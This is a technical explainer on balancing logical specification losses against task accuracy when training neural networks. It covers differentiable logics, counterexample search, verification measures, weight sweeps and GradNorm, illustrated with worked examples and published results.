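# Balancing logical specification losses against task accuracy in neural network training

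## Training on data and on a logical rule at the same time

Property-driven training is a family of methods for teaching a neural network a logical rule along with labelled examples. The rule may state a physical fact, for example that a photograph of a die never shows two opposite faces. It may specify which mistakes matter less, so that a network that misreads a speed limit sign picks another speed limit sign rather than a stop sign. Or it may be a safety requirement that an aircraft's collision-avoidance network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is dangerously near. In loss-based methods, the developer turns the rule into a number that grows as the network breaks it, adds that number to the ordinary training loss, and uses gradient descent to reduce the sum. The developer must also choose how much weight to give the rule relative to the data, which affects how often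 the trained network obeys the rule and how well it does its original task.

### A rule that the data does not teach

Take a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. For each image the network outputs ten probabilities, one per digit. A reasonable thing to ask of it is that small changes to an image should barely move the output. For a network N and an image x, the rule is:

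for every x′ in B(x; ε): ‖N(x′) − N(x)‖∞ ≤ δ

Here B(x; ε) is the set of images in which every pixel is within ε of the same pixel of x. It is usually called the ε-ball, although it is a cube. The left side of the inequality is the largest of the ten changes in probability, and δ is the largest change the rule allows.

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, trained a small network on MNIST in the ordinary way and then tested it against this rule, with ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.1. The network classified 99.17% of the test images correctly, but a search of the ε-ball around each image found violations for all but 0.02% of them. An ε of 0.4 is large when pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, but the result was similar at ε = 0.3 with a stricter δ of 0.05. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven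 Machine Learning*, used those settings, and their conventionally trained network reached 99.30% accuracy while the search found violations for all but 0.49% of images.

A network can be highly accurate and still fail the rule almost completely because the usual training loss depends only on its outputs at the training images. Two networks with the same loss can therefore behave quite differently on images a short distance away. Applying the rule to the training images alone does not help much. The Maynooth group did this in an earlier comparison and found that the rules had little influence on learning, which they attributed to a shortage of violations in the data.

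The rule cannot replace the data, because a network that gave the same ten probabilities for every image would satisfy the rule perfectly but get only about one digit in ten right.

### The combined objective

The standard way to train for both is to minimise a weighted sum:

L = L_P + λ·L_C

L_P is the task loss, the ordinary training loss on labelled data. For classifiers it is usually cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. L_C is the specification loss, a differentiable penalty that grows as the network violates the rule. For the digit rule, the simplest choice is the amount by which the largest change in output exceeds δ, or zero if it does not. λ is the weight.

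At each step, gradient descent moves the network's parameters against the gradient of L, which is the gradient of L_P plus λ times the gradient of L_C. Doubling λ doubles the rule's contribution to the step and leaves the data's contribution unchanged. Once training reaches a minimum of L, any tiny parameter change that lowers L_C by some amount raises L_P by λ times that amount.

Papers write the sum in different ways, so readers have to convert the weights before comparing them. Flinkow and colleagues' 2024 comparison puts a separate coefficient on each loss, while the 2025 framework multiplies the task loss by λ and the specification loss by 1 − λ. The location of the minimum depends only on the ratio of the coefficients, so a split of 0.8 for the task and 0.2 for the rule corresponds to λ = 0.25 in the form above.

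The digit rule begins with "for every x′", so a penalty at one arbitrary nearby image would not capture it. The objective has to use the worst image in the ball:

L = L_P(x, y) + λ · max L_C(x, x′, y), with the maximum over all x′ in B(x; ε)

where y is the correct label of x. If the penalty is zero at the worst point, the rule holds everywhere in the ball.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, list several architectures that enforce rules by construction through a dedicated layer. These architectures therefore need no loss weight, but they restrict which rules a developer can use.

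### Finding a violation, then training on it

Nobody can check every point in a 784-dimensional cube, so training approximates the maximum by searching for counterexamples. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues, 2019) built this idea into a system for training networks with logical constraints, and later work has largely kept its procedure. Each training step first holds the network's parameters fixed and searches for an image x′ near x that breaks the rule as badly as possible. It then holds x′ fixed and uses gradient descent to update the parameters, reducing L_P at x plus λ times L_C at x′. The next step starts a new search because the update has changed the network, and the old x′ may no longer break the rule.

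The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the ball and computes how L_C would change with each pixel. It then shifts every pixel a small step in the direction that raises L_C and moves any pixel outside the ball back to the edge. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the resulting image. Despite its name, the method performs gradient ascent here, because the goal is to make the penalty as large as possible.

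PGD can miss violations, and its success depends heavily on the step size and the number of rounds. Flinkow and colleagues therefore switched in 2024 to Auto-PGD, a variant by Croce and Hein that adjusts the step size as it runs, so that only the number of rounds has to be chosen. They used 20 to 40 rounds with 3 to 70 random restarts during training, and twice as many rounds during testing. Even the smallest of these settings requires 60 forward and backward passes through the network per training step for the search alone, while ordinary training needs one.

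The form of the specification loss can hinder the search. The simple penalty above is zero at x′ = x, where the output has not moved, and stays zero wherever in the ball the rule holds. A search that starts at x therefore has no gradient to follow. Flinkow and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that this flatness is one reason some specification losses train worse than others, though they acknowledge that their experiments do not fully separate it from other differences between the losses.

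However well the search is tuned, the image it returns has a penalty no larger than that of the true worst image. Training therefore reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan point out in *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*. A low value of L_C at the end of training proves nothing about the points that the search never visited.

### Turning a formula into a number

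The digit rule needs only one comparison, but rules with "and", "or" and "not" need a systematic translation. A differentiable logic provides one by mapping logical formulas to functions that gradient descent can minimise. Two families are common. DL2, the logic in the system of the same name, gives each formula a penalty of 0 or more, where 0 means that the formula is true. Fuzzy logics, which are much older than deep learning, give each formula a degree of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and subtracting this from 1 gives a loss. Gödel logic is among the simplest fuzzy logics.

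| | DL2 | Gödel fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0 to ∞ | 0 to 1 |
| Value for "true" | 0 | 1 |
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) | 1 − max(a − b, 0) / (abs(a) + abs(b)) |
| A and B | A + B | min(A, B) |
| A or B | A × B | max(A, B) |
| not A | push "not" inwards to the comparisons | 1 − A |
| Specification loss | the value itself | 1 − the value |

Machine learning researchers added the fuzzy entry for a ≤ b because fuzzy logics traditionally have no comparison operator. This version is the one Flinkow and colleagues used in 2024. DL2's "or" multiplies the losses of its two sides, so the loss is zero when either side is satisfied.

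For example, suppose the digit rule covers only two of the ten outputs, which move by distances d₁ and d₂, and δ = 0.1. The formula is then "d₁ ≤ 0.1 and d₂ ≤ 0.1". If the search finds an image with d₁ = 0.3 and d₂ = 0.15, the network violates both conditions.

In DL2, the first comparison gives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and the second gives 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05. DL2 treats "and" as addition, so the specification loss is 0.25.

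In Gödel logic, the first comparison has a truth value of 1 − 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and the second has a truth value of 1 − 0.05/0.25 = 0.8. The "and" takes the smaller value, 0.5, so the specification loss is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The same network, on the same image and under the same rule, therefore has a specification loss twice as large in one logic as in the other. This factor is not constant, so halving λ would not correct for it in general. Suppose instead that all ten outputs move by 0.15 and the rule covers all of them. DL2 adds ten penalties of 0.05 for a loss of 0.5, while Gödel logic takes the worst comparison, for a loss of 0.2. Unlike the Gödel loss, the DL2 loss grows with the length of the rule.

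The gradients, which determine the parameter updates, differ just as much. For a single violated comparison d ≤ 0.1, the DL2 penalty has a constant slope of 1 in d. The fuzzy loss is (d − 0.1)/(d + 0.1), and its slope is 0.2/(d + 0.1)², which is 5 just past the boundary and 0.2 at d = 0.9. With the same λ, the fuzzy loss therefore has five times DL2's gradient on slight violations and a fifth of it on severe ones, so no single conversion factor makes the two agree.

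The size of a DL2 loss also depends on the units of the quantities being compared. The false claim 21 ≤ 20 has a loss of 1, and the false claim 21,000 ≤ 20,000 has a loss of 1,000. A rule about probabilities and a rule about altitudes in feet could therefore need very different weights in DL2, even if engineers cared about them equally. The fuzzy comparison gives both false claims a loss of about 0.024. A fuzzy specification loss can never add more than λ to the total, whereas the task loss has no upper limit.

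In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026), Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues observe that existing logics produce losses with different domains. The loss from one logic they study, named after Signal Temporal Logic, ranges from −∞ to +∞. With such a loss, gradient descent can keep lowering the total loss after the network satisfies the rule, by satisfying it with a wider margin. A published value of λ therefore means little without the logic and rule it was used with, whether it was set by grid search or adjusted during training.

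### Measuring whether the rule holds

Four measures recur in this literature. Prediction accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly. The other three concern the rule, and their definitions come from Casadio and colleagues (2022).

Constraint accuracy is the share of randomly sampled nearby inputs on which the rule holds. It roughly indicates how often an ordinary user would run into a violation, but it is the weakest of the three measures as evidence that the rule holds, because random points in a high-dimensional cube seldom land on a violation even when one is close by. The ordinary MNIST network from the 2024 comparison had a constraint accuracy of 79.41%, although the search found violations around almost every image.

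The 0.02% figure for that network is its constraint security, the share of test inputs for which an attack finds no violation. The attack is normally the same kind of search that training uses, so the figure depends on the strength of the attack as well as on the network. In a 2026 study, Flinkow and colleagues trained MNIST networks with Gödel logic to keep the correct digit's score highest throughout a ball of radius 0.2. When they attacked with a search built on the same Gödel loss, constraint security was 94.7% on average over five runs. A stronger search, built on a different logic's loss, reduced it to 0.3% for the same networks.

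Verified satisfaction is the share of test inputs for which a formal verifier proves that the rule holds over the whole region. It is the most rigorous measure because a proof covers every point in the ball, not just those a search tries. It was 0.0% for the Gödel networks above. If the proof for an input is correct, no attack within the ball can make the network break the rule, so constraint security cannot be lower than verified satisfaction on the same images.

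Constraint accuracy has no such fixed relation to constraint security. In a 2024 experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network trained with Gödel logic had a constraint accuracy of 65.08% and a constraint security of 86.08%. Random sampling found violations more often than the attack did, which suggests that the attack was weak and that the 86.08% overstates the network's security.

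Verification takes a lot of computation, and researchers have so far used it mainly on very small networks. The 2024 experiments used Marabou, a verifier that can in principle settle any query but may take far too long. The researchers gave it 30 seconds per image on a network with only 4 and 8 filters in its two convolutional layers. Their tools could not handle a rule that compares two runs of the same network, so they replaced it with one requiring the raw score of the correct digit to stay at or above 3.0. After training with DL2 at ε = 0.4, constraint security on this rule was 100%, and verified satisfaction was 20.51%. The second figure excludes 144 of the 500 images, on which Marabou ran out of time. Counting those as unproven lowers it to about 15%. When the ball was shrunk to ε = 0.1, Marabou proved the rule for 99.80% of the images it finished.

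Even a complete set of proofs would cover only the neighbourhoods of the images chosen for checking. When a network's inputs are a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed, a developer can specify the region of interest directly and verify all of it. Nobody knows how to specify the set of all meaningful photographs, so for networks that take photographs as input, the rule can be verified only around a sample of them.

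## Fixed weights and how they are searched for

The simplest way to balance the two losses is to choose λ before training and keep it fixed. Optimisation researchers call the weighted sum a scalarisation, because it turns two quantities into one that gradient descent can minimise. In practice a developer trains one network for each of several values of λ and keeps the network with the best results.

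### An exchange rate between the losses

At a smooth minimum of L = L_P + λ·L_C, the gradient of the sum is zero, so:

∇L_P = −λ·∇L_C

The two gradients point in opposite directions, and the task gradient is λ times as long as the specification gradient, so a small reduction in L_C increases L_P by λ times as much. The equation does not contain the size of L_C itself, so a constant λ sets the rate at which the losses trade off, and the level of satisfaction depends on how strongly the data conflict with the rule.

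For example, let a problem have a single parameter θ, the task loss L_P = (θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1, and the rule θ ≤ 0.4. DL2 turns the rule into the penalty max(θ − 0.4, 0). Above 0.4, the derivative of the task loss plus λ times the penalty is 2(θ − 1) + λ, which is zero at θ = 1 − λ/2. Raising λ by 0.2 therefore lowers the optimal θ by 0.1, until it reaches 0.4 at λ = 1.2. From there on, the rule holds exactly and a larger λ changes nothing, because below 0.4 the penalty is zero and the task loss still decreases as θ rises.

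The threshold of 1.2 is the steepness of the task loss at θ = 0.4, and it is also the Lagrange multiplier of this problem. It depends on the data as much as on the rule, so a developer cannot work it out from the rule alone. If the task loss were (θ − 2)², the threshold would be 3.2, and a λ of 1.2 would leave θ at 1.4, far outside the range the rule allows.

Squaring the penalty to get max(θ − 0.4, 0)² moves the minimum to θ = (1 + 0.4λ)/(1 + λ). The remaining violation, 0.6/(1 + λ), shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero.

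| λ | θ with the plain penalty | θ with the squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.406 |

The squared penalty fails because its slope falls to zero at the boundary. The task loss still has a slope of −1.2 there, so no finite λ can balance the two.

The plain penalty is also used outside DL2. *Constraint-Aware Discrete Black-Box Optimization Using Tensor Decomposition* (2026) describes a model that predicts the value of each configuration in a search space. The prediction for an infeasible configuration must be above a threshold. Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic converts this rule into a penalty equal to the amount by which the prediction falls short of the threshold. Training adds this penalty, weighted by a single λ, to the data-fitting loss.

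In the table, a λ of 10 with the plain penalty adds no extra task loss at the exact minimum, but gradient descent takes finite steps and can overshoot that minimum. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 10, the slope just above θ = 0.4 is 8.8, so one step moves θ to about −0.48, where the task loss is 2.19 instead of 0.36. The value then climbs back, crosses the boundary and jumps again. An oversized weight can therefore reduce accuracy even when the rule already holds.

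Some systems also smooth the corner of the penalty so that it has a derivative everywhere. One way is to replace max(a, 0) with the log-sum-exp function γ·log(e^(a/γ) + 1), where γ is a small constant. This halves the slope at the boundary, so in the one-parameter problem θ reaches 0.4 at λ = 2.4 instead of 1.2. Larger weights move θ slightly into the region that satisfies the rule.

*Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026) groups DL2 with several other logical losses because each gives training a soft signal and none guarantees the result. The one-parameter problem shows the limits of this grouping, since its exact minimum does satisfy the rule with the right penalty and a large enough weight. However, the developer cannot tell from the procedure whether the weight was large enough or whether training found the minimum.

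### Models that no weight selects

Suppose that training could produce only three networks:

| Network | L_P | L_C | L at λ = 0.5 | L at λ = 1 | L at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Network B has a lower specification loss than A and a lower task loss than C, but no λ gives it the lowest weighted sum. Its sum is lower than A's only if 0.6 + 0.6λ < λ, which requires λ > 1.5, and lower than C's only if 0.6 + 0.6λ < 1, which requires λ < 0.67. A has the lowest sum when λ < 1, and C has the lowest when λ > 1. A developer who needed a specification loss of at most 0.7 with the smallest possible task loss should choose B, but a search over λ would never return it.

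All three networks lie on the Pareto front, the set of models for which no other model lowers one loss without raising the other. On a plot of L_P against L_C, networks with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and minimising the sum moves this line as far towards the origin as it can go while still touching a network. That network can be A or C but not B, because B lies behind the straight segment joining them, on the side away from the origin. If B's losses were 0.4 and 0.4, it would lie in front of the segment, and any λ between 0.67 and 1.5 would select it. A stretch of the front that lies behind such a segment is called non-convex.

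If both losses are convex functions of the parameters, this problem does not arise. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) notes that in this case sweeping the weights is enough to explore the whole front, and that no other algorithm can do better than a well-chosen weighted sum trained to convergence. In the one-parameter problem with the plain penalty, for example, the front is the curve L_P = (0.6 − L_C)², and each point on it has its own λ between 0 and 1.2.

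Neural network losses are not convex in the network's parameters. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) and *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning and Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2021) both warn that weighted sums can miss parts of a non-convex front, citing the same chapter of a textbook by Boyd and Vandenberghe. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proved that weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal models even for a network with two linear layers, which is about the mildest departure from a convex problem. The paper also gives conditions under which sweeping the weights reaches the whole front, but in some cases these conditions require a matrix from a very small class.

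The choice of logic alone can change the shape of the front so that no fixed weight reaches some of its points. In the one-parameter problem, replacing the DL2 penalty with the fuzzy comparison from the previous section gives L_C = (θ − 0.4)/(θ + 0.4) above the boundary. At λ = 1, the weighted sum is lowest at both θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.6, where it equals 0.36. As λ rises past 1, the best θ jumps from 0.6 to 0.4. No weight gives a value in between, although every such value is on the front. With DL2, λ = 1 gave θ = 0.5.

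### What a sweep should look like

A weighted sum does guarantee one thing if training reaches the true minimum. Let P₁ and C₁ be the task and specification losses of the best network at weight λ₁, and let P₂ and C₂ be those of the best network at a larger weight λ₂. Each network is at least as good as the other under its own weight, so P₁ + λ₁C₁ ≤ P₂ + λ₁C₂ and P₂ + λ₂C₂ ≤ P₁ + λ₂C₁. Rearranged, these give:

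λ₁(C₁ − C₂) ≤ P₂ − P₁ ≤ λ₂(C₁ − C₂)

Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, C₁ − C₂ cannot be negative. Raising the weight therefore never raises the specification loss or lowers the task loss, even when the front is non-convex. The rise in task loss per unit of specification loss removed lies between the two weights.

Real sweeps often break this pattern, either because training does not reach the true minimum or because the reported measure, such as accuracy on test images, does not follow the training losses.

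### The 2023 grid search

In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) ran the most thorough early search for λ in this literature. They compared DL2 with several fuzzy logics on three image collections: Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs). To give the rules a chance to help, they trained on 10% of Fashion-MNIST, 50% of CIFAR-10 and 90% of GTSRB, and mislabelled 10% of the training images.

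On the first two collections, the rule concerned similar classes. For example, if the network gave "dog" a probability of at least one tenth, it had to rate "cat" at least as likely as "truck". For traffic signs, the total probability of a group of related signs, such as all speed limits, had to be either very high or very low. The researchers applied both rules only at the training images, without searching for counterexamples.

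For every combination of image collection, rule and logic, they trained for the same number of epochs (passes through the training data) with each of 15 weights: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, and the whole numbers from 1 to 10. They kept the weight with the highest combined prediction and constraint accuracy. The next table shows the chosen weights for the class-similarity rule and the resulting prediction and constraint accuracy in per cent. The fuzzy entries differ in how they translate "if A then B".

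| Translation of "if A then B" | Fashion-MNIST: λ | Prediction / constraint | CIFAR-10: λ | Prediction / constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (data only) | – | 77.55 / 84.31 | – | 79.06 / 48.65 |
| DL2 | 0.6 | 77.88 / 89.15 | 0.4 | 78.55 / 52.21 |
| Gödel | 3.0 | 63.46 / 91.30 | 1.2 | 77.65 / 81.56 |
| Kleene-Dienes | 0.8 | 75.39 / 80.59 | 0.6 | 78.82 / 72.94 |
| Łukasiewicz | 4.0 | 64.64 / 97.28 | 6.0 | 76.06 / 87.75 |
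| Goguen | 3.0 | 67.25 / 95.54 | 10.0 | 74.83 / 88.67 |
| Reichenbach | 0.8 | 76.79 / 92.56 | 0.8 | 79.14 / 80.51 |
| Reichenbach, sigmoidal | 0.8 | 77.06 / 93.63 | 0.8 | 78.30 / 80.87 |
| Reichenbach, squared | 1.0 | 76.88 / 95.94 | 1.6 | 78.31 / 90.74 |
| Yager | 1.0 | 74.14 / 80.15 | 0.8 | 77.81 / 73.19 |

For the traffic-sign rule, the chosen weight was 7.0 for DL2 and 5.0 for each of the four fuzzy logics tested. The weights chosen for DL2 alone thus ranged from 0.4 to 7.0, depending on the images and the rule. For the Goguen implication on CIFAR-10, the best weight was 10, the largest on the grid, so a larger weight might have scored higher.

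The table contains two weights, 1.2 and 1.6, that are not in the stated grid. Flinkow and colleagues also show results for 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 in their talk slides, so they evidently searched at least some combinations more finely than the paper describes.

If "combined" accuracy in the selection rule means the sum of the two accuracies, a point of prediction accuracy counts the same as a point of constraint accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the Łukasiewicz network lost 12.9 points of prediction accuracy and gained 13.0 points of constraint accuracy, so its sum is slightly higher than that of the network trained on data alone. The Gödel, Kleene-Dienes and Yager networks have lower sums than the data-only network, and the last two are worse on both measures. Since the grid included zero, strictly applying the rule would have selected a weight of zero for these three. Presumably the researchers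 compared only the non-zero weights, or the final runs came out differently from the search runs.

Accuracy did not change monotonically with λ, so results at two weights did not reliably predict the result at a weight between them. Shorter runs did not reliably identify the best weight either, because the best weight after a few epochs was not necessarily the best after the full run. Flinkow and colleagues therefore had no quick way to narrow the search, and they called the approach "very expensive and not feasible for real-world application". A poor choice of λ could even make a weak logic outperform a strong one.

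The search tried 15 weights for each of 23 combinations of logic and image dataset, or 345 training runs. At 200 epochs per run and the epoch times listed in the paper, the runs take about 39 hours in total on a single GeForce RTX 4090 graphics card. That is manageable for a research group with small networks. But these runs had no counterexample search, which needs at least 60 extra passes through the network per training step in the group's later experiments. If training time grew in proportion, the same grid would take about three months.

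### Other measured effects of the weight

*Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (Chevallier and Whyte, 2022) varied the weight in a different kind of task. The network learned to draw a path of 100 points in the plane by imitating a demonstrator, and the task loss was the average squared distance from the demonstrated path. The rules were written in linear temporal logic, which can express "always", "eventually" and "until". One compound rule required the path to always stay out of a circle of radius 0.1, eventually touch a given point and never rise above a height of 0.8.

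With a weight of 1, the path briefly entered the circle and stopped just short of the point. With a weight of 4, it avoided the circle and came closer to the point. The average losses over five runs changed far less than one would expect from the picture, with the imitation loss rising from 0.0318 to 0.0358 and the constraint loss falling from 0.0291 to 0.0269.

Most of the remaining constraint loss comes from smoothing. Chevallier and Whyte used the log-sum-exp function with γ = 0.005, and by their definition a 100-point path that obeys an "always" rule with room to spare still has a loss of about 0.005 × ln 101, or 0.023. The compound rule's two "always" parts raise this minimum to roughly 0.027. The heavier weight therefore removed nearly all of the loss it could.

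The trade-off also fits the inequality above, since imitation loss rose by about 1.8 for each unit of constraint loss removed, which is between the two weights of 1 and 4. However, the evidence is thin. The weight should not affect the two unconstrained baselines, yet their imitation losses differ by 0.0011, more than a quarter of the reported increase.

Logical losses can improve accuracy. *Neural Logic Reasoning* (Shi et al., 2020) trains separate modules for "and", "or" and "not", with penalties that encourage them to obey laws such as "not not A equals A". The task was to predict whether logical expressions are true, given other expressions over the same hidden variables. On a dataset with 1,000 variables and 3,000 expressions, adding the penalties at a weight of 0.01 raised accuracy from 83.5% to 94.4%. Shi et al. used a weight of 0.1 for a dataset ten times as large.

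As they increased the weight, performance first improved and then declined. They attribute the decline to a heavy penalty restricting what the network can express and how well it generalises. A larger λ cannot lower the task loss on the training data at the true minimum, but it can still improve accuracy on unseen expressions, which is what they measured.

Shi and colleagues had two more weights to set. One controlled a penalty on vector length, which they added because training could otherwise satisfy the logical penalties trivially by making the vectors longer. The other controlled a penalty on large parameters. A grid search over 15 values for each of the three weights would require 3,375 training runs.

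The weight has little effect when the network already learns the rule from the data. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tests semantic loss, which penalizes a network for giving probability to outputs that violate a formula, using formulas written by language models. For most formulas the penalty barely changed the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1; the average change was between 0 and +0.02. Heavily constrained tasks benefited more, with gains of 0.11 to 0.15 on sudoku. The paper suggests that the ordinary classification loss probably already leads the network to give invalid combinations little probability.

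### The convex form and a finer sweep

Many papers write the objective so that the two weights add up to 1:

L = α·L_P + (1 − α)·L_C

In this form a larger α puts more weight on the data, and the equivalent λ is (1 − α)/α. Values of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 for α correspond to λ values of 19, 1 and about 0.05. Evenly spaced values of α therefore cover a wide range of λ, but they are close together where λ is small and far apart where it is large.

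The two forms can still behave differently in training. In the usual form, raising λ makes the total gradient larger, which acts partly like raising the learning rate. In the convex form, the step that took θ from 0.4 to −0.48 in the example above would have taken it only to 0.32. Adam, a widely used optimiser, removes most of this difference because it rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients.

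*Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (Mezini, Umili and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most detailed recent sweeps of α in the convex form. Its networks read the first part of a record of events, such as the steps in a hospital case, and predict the rest. The rules are temporal, for example that one activity must eventually be followed by another. The researchers trained with ten values of α from 0.05 to 0.95 on three event logs, with four levels of random errors in the training data, and averaged 15 runs per setting. They measured how often the predicted sequence obeyed the rules and how similar it was to the real one, where 100% means identical.

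The next table shows part of the sweep for their "global" loss on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. This loss samples whole sequences from the network and penalises a low probability of satisfying the rules.

| α | Equivalent λ | Sepsis log, 40% errors: satisfaction / similarity | BPI 2013 log, 20% errors: satisfaction / similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 100 / 55.5 | 100 / 81.2 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 100 / 55.4 | 100 / 81.5 |
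| 0.45 | 1.2 | 99.9 / 69.0 | 100 / 81.4 |
| 0.65 | 0.54 | 99.8 / 72.2 | 100 / 81.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 99.8 / 72.6 | 100 / 93.9 |
| 0.85 | 0.18 | 99.3 / 73.8 | 100 / 93.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 92.4 / 69.9 | 99.5 / 93.7 |
| 1 | 0 (data only) | 58.9 / 68.1 | 99.0 / 93.5 |

On the sepsis log, even a λ of 0.05 raised satisfaction from 58.9% to 92.4%, and similarity was highest at λ = 0.18. Increasing λ further raised satisfaction by less than one point and eventually lowered similarity by 18 points. This is likely because the penalty stays above zero as long as the network gives any probability to sequences that break the rules, while the reported satisfaction counts only the sequence the network outputs. The loss therefore continues to affect training after measured satisfaction reaches 100%.

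On the BPI 2013 log, similarity hardly changed over most of the range, then jumped by more than 12 points as λ fell from 0.54 to 0.33, while satisfaction stayed at 100%. With 40% errors in the data, the jump came between λ = 0.33 and λ = 0.18 instead. A sweep that passed over a non-convex part of the front would produce this pattern, but so would training that settled in different local minima at different weights. In either case, a developer who tried only weights of 0.5 and above would have concluded that satisfying the rules necessarily lowered similarity by 12 points.

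The sensitivity depends on the loss as well as the task. Mezini and colleagues also tested a "local" loss, which penalises the network at each step for giving probability to a next event that would make a violation certain. With this loss, similarity on the BPI 2013 log stayed within one percentage point of 93.5% at every α.

These results probably overstate how much the logical losses help. The researchers mined the rules from the test data, keeping those that at least 85% of test sequences obeyed, and then removed every sequence that broke them. They added errors only to the training sequences, so the right answers were guaranteed to satisfy the rules.

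### Changing the weight on a timetable

A developer can also fix a schedule for λ in advance. The simplest is a warm-up, in which the network trains on data alone for some epochs before λ switches from 0 to its final value. A ramp raises λ gradually, for example as λ(t) = λ_max · min(1, t/T), where t is the current epoch and T is the length of the ramp.

The argument for starting with a low weight is that an untrained network can satisfy some rules without having learned anything. An untrained digit classifier, for example, obeys the digit rule because its output hardly varies. A heavy weight from the first step penalises the network for varying its output, which it must do to tell the digits apart.

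In a convex problem, the weight schedule affects only how quickly training reaches the minimum, because the minimum depends only on the final weight. In a non-convex problem, the schedule can also affect which minimum training reaches. In the one-parameter problem with the fuzzy penalty and λ = 1, a run that starts at θ = 0 settles at 0.4, where the rule holds. A run with warm-up, which first trains on data alone, reaches θ = 1 and moves back only to 0.6 when the penalty is switched on, so it ends where the rule fails. The loss barrier between these two minima is only about 0.001 high, so the randomness of ordinary training would easily carry θ across it, but the barriers in a large network may be higher.

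The squared penalty gives a different reason to increase λ gradually. It needs a large λ to bring the violation close to zero, and a large λ makes the loss surface steep. In the one-parameter problem, gradient descent is stable at learning rates below 1 on the task loss alone, but only below about 0.01 when λ = 100. Starting with a small λ lets training cover most of the distance to the solution in large steps, although the learning rate still has to fall before λ reaches its final value.

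A schedule also adds to the search, because the developer has to choose the length of the warm-up or ramp as well as the final weight. The studies in this section all held their weights constant within a run, so their results do not show whether a schedule would have helped. By 2026 Flinkow and colleagues in the Maynooth group, which had run the 2023 grid search, were instead setting λ in proportion to the ratio of the two gradients' lengths.

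## Weights set from gradient sizes or learned during training

A fixed λ sets the relative weight of the two losses, but how strongly the rule affects the network at any moment also depends on the size of the specification loss's gradient, which changes throughout training. Adaptive methods therefore recompute the weight during training, usually at every step. The best-known ones come from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once, such as estimating the distance to each pixel in a photograph and naming the object it belongs to. In property-driven training, researchers treat the logical rule as another task.

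### GradNorm

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, start from the observation that a task dominates training by producing large gradients. Their algorithm adjusts the weights until each task's gradient has a chosen length. With one weight for the data and one for the rule, the total loss is:

L = w_P·L_P + w_C·L_C

Both weights start at 1, and λ in the usual form is w_C/w_P. Each training step then adds the following calculation.

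GradNorm first measures the length of each weighted gradient, G_P = ‖w_P·∇L_P‖ and G_C = ‖w_C·∇L_C‖, and takes their average. For example, if both weights are still 1, G_P is 2.0 and G_C is 0.2, the average is 1.1. To save time, Chen and colleagues measure the gradients only on the last layer that the tasks share, which kept the increase in training time to about 5% on one dataset.

GradNorm then measures the fraction of each loss's initial value that remains. Suppose that 0.5 of the task loss and 0.9 of the specification loss remain. It divides each fraction by their average, 0.7, which gives r_P = 0.71 and r_C = 1.29. A value above 1 means that the loss is falling more slowly than average.

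The target length for each gradient is the average length multiplied by r^β, where β controls how strongly the method favours the slower loss. With β = 1, the targets are 1.1 × 0.71 = 0.79 for the task and 1.1 × 1.29 = 1.41 for the rule. With β = 0, both targets are 1.1.

The weights change by gradient descent on a separate loss, which adds up the distances between actual and target lengths:

L_grad = |G_P − 0.79| + |G_C − 1.41|

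GradNorm holds the targets constant during this update because the weights could otherwise reduce L_grad by shrinking towards zero. In the example, the task gradient is too long and the rule's gradient is too short, so w_P falls and w_C rises. Chen and colleagues update the weights using Adam with a learning rate of 0.025. Adam's first step moves each weight by that amount, so w_P becomes 0.975, w_C becomes 1.025, and λ is 1.05.

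Finally, GradNorm rescales the weights so they add up to the number of tasks, here 2. Without this step, both weights could grow together, which would act like a rising learning rate.

One step barely changes λ. If the gradients and the loss fractions stayed as they are, the weights would keep moving for about 36 steps and settle at 0.105 and 1.895, where λ is 18. For two losses and β = 1, this balance point has a simple form:

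λ = (‖∇L_P‖ / ‖∇L_C‖) × (fraction of L_C remaining / fraction of L_P remaining)

In the example this is 10 × 1.8.

Chen and colleagues tested GradNorm on photographs of rooms, with tasks such as estimating depth and surface direction. They also trained 100 networks with random fixed weights, and none matched the GradNorm network. But they stopped all these runs after 15,000 of the usual 80,000 steps, and the Maynooth grid search later showed that the best weight in a short run may not be the best in a full one.

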